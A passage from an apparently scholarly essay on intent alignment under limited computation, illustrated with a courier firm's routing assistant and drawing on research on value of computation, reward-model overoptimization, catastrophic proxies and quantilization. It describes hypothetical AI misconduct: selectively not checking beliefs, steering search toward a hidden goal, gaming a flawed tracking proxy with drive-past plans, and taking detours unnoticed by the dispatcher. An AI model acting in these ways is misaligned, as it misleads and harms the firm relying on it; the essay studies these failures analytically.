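An agent can also keep its credences favorable to another goal by not calculating. Suppose that after twenty seconds the assistant gives a credence of 0.8 to "the depot route is shorter" and has ten seconds left, which is enough to check. It stops and returns the depot route, as it does every morning that this route leads, but it uses the full thirty seconds whenever the leading route avoids the depot. Each choice is aligned relative to P₂₀, but the assistant keeps that credence only because it never runs the calculation that might refute it.

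To catch this, the firm has to look at the process that produced the belief. Thorstad describes two ways of relating a belief to the inquiry that produced it. On the *indirect* reading, which he attributes to Herbert Simon, we first judge the inquiry and then apply the same verdict to the belief. On the *direct* reading, beliefs and inquiries are separate objects, and a verdict on one implies nothing about the other. Thorstad adopts the direct reading and defends a strict separation between the two levels in *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, a post about his book on the subject.

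*Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* (2023), which opposes basing all norms of belief on norms of inquiry, points out that an intuitively irrational belief can promote inquiry. An assistant that always overrated its chance of finding a shorter route would search longer and might find more of them, so its optimism could serve the firm well without being rational. Conversely, the assistant that refuses to check the depot route may be perfectly calibrated even though its belief hinders inquiry, if depot routes really are shorter on 80% of the mornings when it stops. These cases count against the indirect reading, although it would offer an appealingly simple way to discredit the assistant's 0.8.

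On the direct reading, the firm can say both that this assistant's credence is accurate and that its way of inquiring is suspect. To count as trying, an agent must then meet one condition on its credence and another on how it inquires.

> An agent tries to do what H wants, relative to its credences P_*n*, if it chooses its action according to EU_*n* and if it chose the computations that led to P_*n* for their expected benefit to H.

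The second condition doesn't require the agent to check everything, because checking takes time. Thorstad argues in *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* that a theory of bounded rationality should recommend quick thinking about minor matters and slow thinking about important ones, other things being equal. The firm can look at whether the assistant follows this pattern. If it spends ten seconds settling a two-minute difference between other routes but doesn't check a 15-minute difference at the depot, time pressure is a poor explanation for the omission. The firm would still have to find out whether the cause was an unwelcome answer or a crude stopping rule.

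The two conditions also settle the case in which the vendor trains the assistant on doctored traffic data. If the assistant sincerely believes that the depot road is clear and directs its calculations toward saving the firm time, it meets both conditions, and the vendor, not the assistant, is working against the firm. But once drivers' reports show vans arriving late every day, the doctored data is no longer an excuse for an assistant that could read those reports in a second and never does.

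## Deciding whose utility function governs what to compute

An agent that chooses its computations for their expected benefit to H needs a way to estimate what each one is worth. *Rational metareasoning* provides one by treating computations as actions that use resources, usually time, and may improve the decision that follows. The estimate therefore depends on a penalty for using resources as well as on H's utility function, and somebody has to decide whose resources the penalty covers.

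### The value of one more computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the *value of computation*, or VOC, in the late 1980s. Let *b* be the agent's current beliefs and *b*′ the beliefs it would have after a computation *c*. In the notation of De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, slightly simplified,

VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[max EU(*a*′ | *b*′) − max EU(*a* | *b*)] − cost(*c*),

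where each maximum is over the available actions and E averages over the beliefs that *c* might produce. The agent runs the computation with the highest value, and acts when no computation has a positive value.

Suppose delivery deadlines rule out the courier firm's quick exact method one morning. After searching for twenty seconds, the assistant estimates a 30% chance of finding a route 8 minutes shorter in the next ten seconds. Each minute on the road lowers the firm's utility by one unit, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 units. Each second of waiting lowers it by 0.2 units, because the van and a loading crew stand idle. Ten more seconds would therefore lose 2 units, for a net gain of 0.4, so the assistant should continue.

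A computation that cannot change the decision has no benefit, however much the agent learns from it. Liu (1999), a summary of a chapter of Russell and Wefald's book, lists this as one of two reasons not to compute. The other is that the delay would do more harm than the computation would do good. If the assistant already knows that route A is at least five minutes faster than route B, working out the exact difference only delays the van.

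Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, applied the rule to the board game Othello. His program ignored any position whose value could not affect which move looked best. It played eight games against a standard search that looked six moves ahead and judged positions the same way. The program won six and examined about 76,000 positions, compared with its opponent's 4.6 million.

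### Looking more than one step ahead

The formula calculates the value of each computation as if the agent would act immediately afterward. Russell and Wefald showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) that this assumption is "untenable in general", although a program that relied on it still played Othello well.

An assistant that follows the *myopic* rule looks only one computation ahead, so it can miss computations that are useful only together. Suppose it needs ten seconds to look up ferry crossing times and another ten to fit a crossing into the round. Neither step alone can change the route, so each has a value of −2. Together they have a 60% chance of saving 8 minutes, an expected gain of 4.8, which leaves a net value of 0.8 after subtracting 4 for the computing time. The assistant never considers the ferry because it evaluates each step separately.

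In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues avoid this by treating the whole deliberation as a single decision problem, a *metalevel decision process*. Its states are the results of the computations so far. In each state the agent can run another computation, which deducts a fixed amount of utility, or stop and take the action that looks best. The value of a policy is the expected utility of the action it takes, minus the expected total deduction for its computations. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, gives the same structure for planning, where the value of exploring one branch depends on which others the agent will explore.

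Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule would run another computation, the best policy would too. The myopic rule can therefore stop too early but never too late. If the assistant estimates that the next ten seconds of computation are worth +0.4 after the firm's costs, stopping there cannot be the best policy for the firm. An estimate of −2 does not prove that the assistant should stop, because those ten seconds might be worthwhile when combined with later computation.

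They also prove that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If knowing the best route would save an expected 6 minutes, and each ten-second block costs 2 units, the best policy runs at most three blocks on average. It may still run many more on a particular morning. In one of their examples, the evidence for and against an option can stay balanced for any length of time, and another computation is worthwhile as long as it does. One very long search is therefore poor evidence that the assistant is wasting the firm's time, and a high average is better evidence.

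### Deciding how to decide

Estimating the value of a computation itself takes computation, so the regress that Das describes for Good's standard also arises here. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) treats the regress as a series of decision problems, each about how to deliberate on the one before it. He requires a solution to identify which of these problems a limited agent faces, show that the agent has a rational option in it, and explain how such an agent could plausibly face it.

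Some theorists analyze the whole chain of higher-order decision problems. They prove that the problems converge on a final one containing every option, or that rational deliberation above a certain level always leads to the same action. Thorstad replies that long or infinite chains have little to do with a limited agent's situation. Jon Elster suggested that the agent should stop at some level and settle for a satisfactory option. Thorstad agrees that some decisions need no higher-order deliberation, but says this claim needs an argument. Satisficing doesn't provide one, since an agent can also deliberate about its aspiration level and the order in which to consider its options.

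Engineers usually stop the regress by making the top level cheap. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, include a small fixed cost for deciding how to divide time between planning a computation and running it. In their simplest case, the only decision is when to stop. If an answer has quality 1 − e^(−*rt*) after *t* seconds, and each second costs *d*, the best stopping time is

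*t*\* = −ln(*d*/*r*) / *r*.

With *r* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.04, the program should compute for 9.16 seconds. The example allows a hundredth of a second to calculate this. The calculation is short because somebody has already measured how fast the answers improve and decided how much utility to subtract for each second of computing.

A designer can also do part of the metareasoning in advance. Russell and Subramanian mention a method that does this so that the running system can quickly estimate the effect of each computation, but they see no reason to think such approximations are optimal. *Learning to select computations* (2017) instead has the agent learn a rule for choosing computations, and finds that a learned rule can come close to the best policy on problems small enough to solve exactly.

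Either way, the agent can apply its rule without deliberating about it, which ends the regress for the agent. The designer still has to choose which problems to build the rule on and how heavily to penalize each computation. The agent then applies that penalty in every later decision, whether or not it reflects how much the computation burdens the person it works for.

### Whose costs count

Early work measured the cost of computing by what it cost the person who needed the answer. Horvitz's 1987 paper, *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, separated the value of a better decision from the costs of reaching it. Those costs included a physician's cost of waiting for a computer's recommendation and the cost of not understanding the reasons for it. Horvitz and Breese describe a hypothetical program for clinicians that bases the cost of delay on an assessment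 of the patient's preferences. For the courier firm, the equivalent costs are the crew's idle time and whatever the firm pays for computing time.

The vendor pays to run the computers. Suppose it makes the assistant count a serving cost of 0.1 units a second, which the firm does not bear, when deciding whether to keep searching. Ten more seconds are then worth 2.4 − 2 − 1 = −0.6 units, so the assistant stops. It still returns the route that looks best for the firm among those it has found, but stopping early saves the vendor one unit and loses the firm an expected 0.4.

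If the vendor instead bills the firm 0.1 units a second, the firm bears the full cost of 0.3, and stopping is right for it. The program, the estimates and the route are the same in both cases, so an observer cannot tell whether the search was faithful without also knowing who pays.

A vendor that profits from each second it bills has the opposite interest. Suppose another ten seconds of searching has a 10% chance of saving 8 minutes. The firm would gain an expected 0.8 units and lose 2 from the delay, before paying the bill. An assistant that keeps searching is serving the vendor, although the dispatcher may think it is unusually diligent.

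Including the cost of delay to someone else can make an agent stop deliberating much sooner. In Horvitz and Breese's example, doubling the cost of delay from 0.04 to 0.08 reduces the best stopping time from 9.16 seconds to 2.23. If the patient bears only half of the higher cost, the shorter deliberation is worth about 0.11 to the patient, compared with 0.23 for the longer one.

An agent may also seem to have its own reason to save computation, since time spent on one decision is not available for the next. Hay and colleagues tested a program for the board game Go that saved unused simulations for later moves. It stopped thinking about a move when another simulation seemed worth less than a fixed threshold, which they set by trial and error. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations allotted to each move, it won 64% of its games against a standard version of the same program. The threshold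 represented the value a simulation could have later in the same game, so stopping early served the original goal of winning.

The courier's assistant does the same if it stops computing to leave time for the firm's next van, but if it stops to free the computer for a project of its own, it is using the firm's computing time for a different goal. A computer shared by two firms is a harder case. Any time given to one firm is taken from the other, so the assistant needs a rule for dividing the time, and both firms must have accepted that rule.

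### Whether an aligned agent must search on its principal's behalf

There is a reasonable case for leaving computation out of intent alignment. Christiano's definition concerns motive, and a limit on thinking need not be a motive. The vendor could have supplied a slower computer, costing the firm just as much, and nobody would call the assistant disloyal for running on it. Foster points out that an ordinary computer process has resource limits imposed from outside and never weighs whether to stop. A timer that cuts off the assistant at twenty seconds works the same way. There is also the worry of a regress, since if the agent must choose its computations for H's benefit, it may seem that it must also choose its method of choosing them for H's benefit, and so on, until no agent qualifies.

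Leaving computation out is a problem because a cost term can steer the search toward almost any goal. Suppose the vendor applies its charge of 0.1 units a second only when the assistant looks at routes that avoid the depot. Ten seconds on those routes still have a value of −0.6. Ten seconds on depot routes have an expected gain of only 2.2, but without the charge their value is +0.2, so the assistant searches there. After many such choices, most of the routes it has found will pass the depot, and it can honestly pick the best of them. A slower computer does not steer the search in this way.

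The regress is less of a threat than it appears, because the firm needs to examine only the levels at which the assistant makes choices. Thorstad separates levels of deliberation as strictly as he separates belief from inquiry, so the firm can approve the assistant's choice of route and reject its choice of search. If a fixed rule governs the search, the assistant makes no higher-level choice to examine, and questions about the rule go to whoever wrote it.

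This suggests treating a limit on the agent differently from a penalty that the agent weighs. The twenty-second timer is a limit, and the assistant can use all twenty seconds for the firm. A penalty that the assistant weighs against the firm's minutes gives it a second goal, even if the penalty is small and the same for every route.

The firm may have agreed to the second goal, however. Suppose the vendor offers a cheaper plan on which the assistant counts the charge of 0.1 units a second. If the firm loses an expected 0.4 units by stopping early on each of 250 mornings a year, it loses 100 units a year to longer routes. If the discount is worth more than that, the firm has good reason to accept, and an assistant that counts the charge is doing what the firm wants. An assistant that insisted on the extra ten seconds would be overriding the firm's decision about its own money.

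This kind of agreement is weaker when the firm can't see what it is giving up. A clause permitting the vendor to "manage computing resources" doesn't state the rate or the expected loss. Agreement to a uniform charge also doesn't cover a charge that favors the depot. And if the assistant stops searching for the vendor's sake while it still has a 30% chance of finding a better route, the agreement doesn't allow it to tell the dispatcher that a better route is unlikely to exist. The condition on the agent's computations therefore has to be qualified.

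> The agent chooses its computations for their expected benefit to H, minus only those costs that H bears or has knowingly accepted.

### Training language models to weigh the cost

Language models often reason in writing before they answer, and each *token*, a word or part of a word, takes computation. De Sabbata and colleagues trained models to reason only as much as seemed worthwhile, using the reward

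R = log π(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log π(*y* | *x*) − γ × length(*z*),

where *x* is the question, *y* the correct answer and *z* the written reasoning. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability π that the model gives to the correct answer. The last term charges γ for each token.

They used 4,096 training questions, split equally among school science, common sense, school mathematics and logical deduction. The model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question. The researchers kept the chains that scored above the average for that question and trained the model on them, for five rounds in all. They compared the result with ordinary prompting and with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning reaches the right answer, however long it is. The table shows the averages for two of Meta's Llama models, with accuracy on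 a rescaled measure.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Prompting with examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Cost-aware training | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Prompting with examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Cost-aware training | 63.5% | 146 |

Cost-aware training used 23% fewer tokens than STaR on the smaller model and 32% fewer on the larger one. The margins of error for accuracy overlap, so it is safest to conclude that using fewer tokens did not reduce accuracy on these tasks.

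A model that uses computation sensibly should also shorten its reasoning more on easy questions than on hard ones. De Sabbata and colleagues counted a question as easy if the untrained model could answer it without reasoning. After training with the new reward, the smaller model used 72 tokens on easy questions and 145 on hard ones, a larger relative gap than STaR produced. The larger model used 89 and 139, or 36% fewer on easy questions, but STaR produced the same relative gap. For this model, then, the new reward mainly taught it to write less on both kinds of question.

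Like the VOC formula, the reward weighs a benefit against a penalty for computation, but nobody measured the penalty. The researchers set its weight, γ, to 0.1 so that the penalties and gains would be similar in size, and they report that small changes made little difference. At that rate, a chain with ten extra tokens must make the correct answer about 2.7 times as probable to earn the same reward. The rate is the same whether the user is idly curious or in a hurry. The stated motive for the work is the expense of running large models. Operators bear that expense first, though users may share it through prices and delays.

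The training also doesn't test whether reasoning was worth doing at all. The term log π(*y* | *x*) is the same for all four chains, so it cancels when the researchers subtract the average. Training favors a chain for doing better than the other three, even if none of the four was worth the computation it took.

On a separate test of general knowledge, the larger model scored 40.2% after STaR, using an average of 154 reasoning tokens per question, and 36.4% after cost-aware training, using 111. The margins of error overlap slightly here too. If the difference is real, cost-aware training saved about 4,300 tokens per hundred questions but produced perhaps three or four fewer correct answers. An operator with millions of casual users might welcome that trade, but a user who needed one of the lost answers would probably have paid for the extra tokens.

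*Length penalties* are a simpler method. De Sabbata and colleagues cite 2025 work by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette, who shortened the mathematical reasoning of existing models by adding a length penalty to the reward for correct answers. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.0001, another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least ten percentage points. The developer sets the penalty before knowing who will use the model or for what, so it matches the user's own trade-off between accuracy and length only by chance. Some products let users adjust how much a model reasons, but the penalty used in training still influences what the model does at each setting.

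Removing the penalty would not make the model account for the user's costs. De Sabbata and colleagues note that the reward models commonly used in training on human feedback push models toward longer reasoning, and without a length penalty, training gives a model no incentive to finish sooner when a user is waiting. To teach the courier's assistant the firm's costs, the vendor would have to state the cost of delay in each training problem, vary it across problems, and use each problem's figure in its reward. The assistant could then learn to search longer when the van is still being repaired than when the crew is standing beside it, waiting to leave.

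## Stating the budget along with the program

An assistant that keeps searching while mechanics repair the van will usually find a better route, but if the score it uses to rank routes is flawed, a longer search can lead it to a worse one. The same program may then serve the firm well with one budget and badly with another, so the claim "this program is aligned" is incomplete unless it includes the budget.

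Bounded optimality already ties a program's standing to a particular machine. We can tie its usefulness to a budget in the same way. For a fixed program, let

V_H(*b*) = E[U(outcome) | the program runs with budget *b*],

where U is H's utility function and the expectation covers the mornings on which the firm will use the assistant.

A low value alone doesn't show that the assistant has another goal, but a value that falls as the budget grows is stronger evidence of one. If extra computation doesn't itself reduce U and the assistant ranks routes accurately, a longer search cannot lower the average value, because the assistant can still return the best route it found earlier. If the average value falls under these conditions, the search must be selecting for something other than U.

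A vendor could make any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

- *Aligned at b* means that the program tries to do what H wants when it runs with budget *b*. The firm can test this with trials at that budget on typical mornings, along with checks on how the assistant chooses its routes and computations.
- *Aligned at every budget up to B* covers a whole range. Trials at *B* alone are not enough, since the program might fail somewhere below it. The firm needs trials across the range, or a reason to think that nothing unexpected happens between the budgets it tested.
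- *Aligned at all budgets* has no upper limit, so trials cannot establish it. It needs a proof, or at least a strong argument, about how the program ranks its options.

### A flaw that a longer search finds

Suppose the assistant samples *n* plans and returns the one with the best tracking score. The firm's tracking system counts a parcel as delivered when the van passes within fifty meters of the address. A plan in which the van drives past without stopping therefore saves time and outranks every plan in which it makes all its stops. If each sampled plan has a 1% chance of skipping stops this way, the chance that the assistant returns such a plan is 1 − 0.99^*n*.

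To calculate V_H, suppose also that an honest plan saves between 0 and 60 minutes compared with the listed order, with every figure in that range equally likely, and that the score ranks honest plans correctly. A drive-past plan costs the firm the equivalent of 100 minutes, because the van has to go out again. Then

V_H(*n*) = 0.99^*n* × 60*n*/(*n* + 1) − (1 − 0.99^*n*) × 100.

| Plans sampled | Chance of returning a drive-past plan | Expected minutes saved |
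|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 29 |
| 5 | 5% | 43 |
| 10 | 10% | 40 |
| 100 | 63% | −42 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | −100 |

The program and the score are the same in every row. The firm does best with five plans, and with 46 or more it would do better without the assistant. If the vendor tested the assistant with five plans and then installed a computer twenty times as fast, an average saving of 43 minutes would become a loss of 42.

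### Measuring the effect in language models

The tracking score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the firm wants. A search favors whatever raises the proxy, even where the proxy is wrong. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then optimize a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

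In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect using models from the GPT-3 family. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* (sampling *n* answers and keeping the highest-scoring one). With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

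They measured the amount of optimization by its *KL divergence*, which describes how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-*n* this is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and
R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

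Here α describes the initial benefit of optimizing, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* to reach a similar result, so budgets stated in KL are comparable only within one method. A claim of alignment up to *B* therefore has to specify the optimization method as well as the amount.

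Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, the model may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once the answers are long enough. Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain the decline, since they show that if the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true score still rises with the proxy, only more slowly. Random errors of this kind in a tracking score would waste some of the courier assistant's search, but they would not make searching 1,000 plans worse than searching ten. That happens because the score is badly wrong about the drive-past plans in particular.

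Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might fail for models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which their own models were too weak to do. Current models are far more capable, so the formulas are a poor basis for setting a budget.

### How far the safe range extends

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that learn from preferences directly, without a separate reward model. It reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments are used in place of people's. These methods have no explicit score for a firm to inspect for flaws.

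Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe budget depends on the amount of preference data. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they proved that

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2*p*M)}),

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons in the data, σ is the spread of the true rewards, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the limit on the gain comes from the data, and more optimization only adds risk. They conclude that the budget should grow with the logarithm of M.

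They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, based on √(log M), explained 99% of the variation in the best gain from best-of-*n*, compared with 57% for a curve based on M. A curve based on log M fit almost as well as the predicted one, so the exact form remains uncertain. Returns diminish sharply with either logarithmic curve. Increasing M 500-fold raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

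A firm that wants to claim alignment up to *B* also needs to know how the true reward changes between the budgets it tests. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the *hacking threshold* as the point beyond which the true reward falls even though the proxy reward keeps rising. They prove that for best-of-*n*, under some technical conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as *n* grows or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, its value between two tested budgets is never below the lower of the two results. But it may instead fall and then rise, in which case the firm could get good results at both budgets and miss a drop between them.

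Their method for finding the threshold needs examples with both proxy and true scores, so the courier firm would have to ask customers whether the parcels arrived. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a more pessimistic way of scoring answers, notes that in earlier work, combining several reward models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### What happens with unlimited optimization

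Two theoretical papers from 2026 analyze what happens as an agent becomes arbitrarily good at pursuing a flawed objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a proxy that depends only on outcomes. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which is no higher than the performance of the best policy chosen without any knowledge.

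They prove that an agent can stay above the threshold only if its proxy contains at least

(1/*p*) × D(V†, *v*)

bits of information about the true reward. Here *p* is the highest chance of reaching any particular outcome on purpose, averaged over possible environments, and *v* is roughly what the agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary reward. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins with those chances of heads. The factor 1/*p* appears because the designer cannot tell in advance which safe outcomes will be attainable, and so has to describe many of them.

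The bound can be small. With V† = 0.5, *v* = 0.01 and *p* at one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, less than 300 kilobytes. It becomes prohibitive in Marklund and colleagues' example of a coding agent because they suppose that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to describe millions or billions of them. The theorem also assumes that the reward for one outcome reveals nothing about the reward for any other. They relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that share a reward, and argue that there would still be too many groups. The weak point of the argument is still how far a real reward model can generalize.

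They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can convey, optimizing some proxy to some limited degree does better than the best uninformed policy, unless the uninformed policies are all equally good in practice. The theorem doesn't give a method for finding that degree.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) judges a proxy by what happens as optimizing power grows without limit. A proxy is catastrophic if every optimizer that pursues it eventually drives human value to its minimum. In a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, an error about a single state is enough to make a proxy catastrophic. In a continuous world, a proxy can be catastrophic no matter how rarely it differs from human values by more than a chosen tolerance. The proof adds a very thin spike to the proxy at the worst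 possible state.

One of their examples is a railroad junction with four settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which leads to a crash, at 0. The proxy assigns the same values to the first three but assigns 1 to the crash. If the agent starts with all four equally likely and weights each by *e*^(*k* × proxy value), the expected human value is 0.50 at *k* = 0, 0.26 at *k* = 10 and less than 0.01 at *k* = 50.

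Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that such proxies exist, and that training may be unlikely to produce them. Even so, their results show that accuracy on most plans can't support a claim about all budgets. The courier's score is right for 99% of plans, and raising that to 99.99% would only postpone the failure to a larger *n*. To make the claim, the firm would need a limit on the error for *every* plan. If the score is never wrong by more than three minutes, the plan with the best score is within six minutes of the best one sampled, whatever *n* is.

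### Agents that rewrite themselves

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove a similar guarantee for agents that act over many steps and can replace their own policies. The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts each later step by a further factor γ, so its discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ). If its utility function is never wrong by more than ε and it optimizes perfectly, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and this limit does not grow over time. The losses from errors in its beliefs or its discount rate also have fixed limits.

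Imperfect optimization is different. Suppose the agent's utility function is correct, but at the start its choices may fall short of the best expected value by up to ε. By step *t*, the worst-case expected loss from that point on is

min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss can reach the maximum of 10 by step 67. A loss of 10 at that step is only about 0.01 when discounted to the start, so the agent may accept a change to its own policy that leads to it. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that perfect optimizers do not deteriorate in this way.

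This is a worst case. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself without restriction and that no human corrects it, and they do not claim that typical agents would deteriorate so badly. If the principal discounts the future as steeply as the agent does, the loss is only ε. The result matters when a designer adds discounting to make planning easier but the principal cares about later steps as much as earlier ones. A claim of alignment then has to specify how long the agent will run, whether it can change its own code, and how much it computes for each decision. The claim can also fail if the budget is too small, because a weaker optimizer may have a larger ε.

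### Limiting optimization on purpose

A designer can have the assistant examine many plans but not always choose the one with the highest score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method for this called *quantilization*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A *q*-quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

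A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any nonnegative cost, its expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of sampling from the base distribution. MIRI reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this guarantee.

Suppose the courier's assistant samples 1,000 plans and returns one of the top 200 at random. On average, ten of those 200 have the courier drive past the addresses, so the chance of returning one is 5%. The expected saving is about 46 minutes, compared with 43 minutes for best-of-*n* with five plans and a loss of 100 minutes for always taking the top plan. Sampling a million plans would not make this method more dangerous.

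The firm still has to choose *q*. If the assistant picked from the top 1%, nearly every plan it returned would be a drive-past. The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. *When to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, bases the guarantee on the assumption that a teacher may leave some failures out of a reward function, but should not leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. If drivers regularly skipped addresses, the base distribution would contain many such plans and the guarantee would be worth little.

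Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. With a 5% chance each morning, the firm should expect about 12 drive-past plans in a year of 250 mornings. If harm depends on a particular series of choices, the 1/*q* factors for each choice multiply together, so ten choices with *q* = 0.2 could make a harmful series almost ten million times as likely.

### Whether a flaw at a larger budget counts now

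A program might send vans past the depot whenever it finds a detour the dispatcher won't notice. With a small computing budget it never finds one, so every route it returns is the best for the firm. A faster computer would let it find such detours but wouldn't change its preference for passing the depot, so it would be odd to say that the program was trying to do what the firm wants before the upgrade. Wei Dai's proposal to judge an AI by what it would achieve with infinite computing power reflects this view, as does the definition of a catastrophic proxy in terms of unlimited optimization.

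On the other view, alignment is a claim about the range of budgets at which people use a system. Christiano already treats alignment as relative to a range of situations, and the budget can be part of the situation. Marklund and colleagues also give a practical reason for this view. Under their assumptions, almost any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes becomes catastrophic with enough capability, so requiring alignment at all budgets would disqualify nearly every agent that pursues such an objective, however well it served people within its limits. A conscientious human dispatcher who trusted the tracking score would also choose a drive-past plan if given a thousand plans ranked by that score, and nobody would conclude that the dispatcher had never been trying.

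V_H does not capture one difference between the dispatcher and the depot program. The dispatcher uses the score as evidence of what the firm wants, and would abandon it on learning that the parcels had not arrived. The depot program takes its detours even though it already has information that they do not serve the firm. The first view is therefore right about the depot program, but a decline at large budgets does not by itself show that an assistant is like it. Testing beyond the intended range is still worthwhile, because a larger budget may reveal a preference that does not appear at a smaller one.

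For day-to-day use, whichever kind of assistant the firm has, it needs the claim about a range and something outside the program to enforce the limit. Unlike a thirty-second limit, a limit on the number of plans would still work after an upgrade to a faster computer, unless the assistant can rent its own computing power.

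## Reading reasoning-effort settings in language models

People who use a language model usually choose a named level of reasoning effort, such as low or high, rather than limit the number of plans it can examine. The model then determines how much computation to use at that level. Suppose the vendor replaces the courier's assistant with a language model that reasons in writing and looks up travel times with a map tool. If the dispatcher changes the setting from low to high and the routes get shorter, the assistant may still not be trying harder, because the setting changes how much it computes but not necessarily what the computation is for.

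### How a model uses computation while answering

*Test-time compute* is the computation a trained model uses while it answers. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes methods that add such computation without changing the model's parameters. The budget for this computation may be measured in samples, reasoning steps, search depth, rounds of checking or calls to outside tools. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) sorts the methods into four groups.

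- **Parallel sampling.** The model answers the same question several times, and the system returns the most common answer or the one a checker prefers.
- **Tree search.** The model proposes several next steps, a checker scores them, and the search continues from the most promising ones.
- **Multi-turn correction.** The model drafts an answer, receives comments or test results, and revises the draft.
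- **Long chain of thought.** The model writes out more reasoning before it answers. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses the term internal scaling for models that adjust the length to the difficulty of the task.

The benefit of extra samples depends on how the system picks among them. Suppose each sample has a 30% chance of giving the right answer and a 40% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. With a checker that recognizes right answers, ten samples succeed with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If the system returns the most common answer instead, drawing more samples makes it more likely to return that wrong answer.

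Two papers from 2024 drew attention to these methods. According to *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025), Bradley Brown and colleagues found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. In one test, the share of software problems that a model solved in at least one attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Charlie Snell and colleagues studied repeated sampling and self-correction, and proposed a way to choose between them to make the best use of a given amount of compute. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* finds no universal law for the gains, which also depend on how difficult the questions are and how accurate the feedback is.

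### What users and developers can set

A *token ceiling* cuts the model off when its output reaches a set length. OpenAI warns that its ceiling counts hidden reasoning as well as visible text, so a developer can pay for thousands of tokens of reasoning and receive no answer. Anthropic's ceiling also counts both, but Anthropic's *Steering thinking* notes that it applies to each request separately. An agent that makes a new request after every tool call can therefore use far more tokens in total than the ceiling.

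An *effort level* is closer to an instruction. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The company's software writes the chosen level into the prompt, and the model responds to it. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* treats the levels as modes that models learn in training. A developer could teach them by adapting cost-aware training, for example by stating the level in each training prompt and penalizing length more heavily at lower levels.

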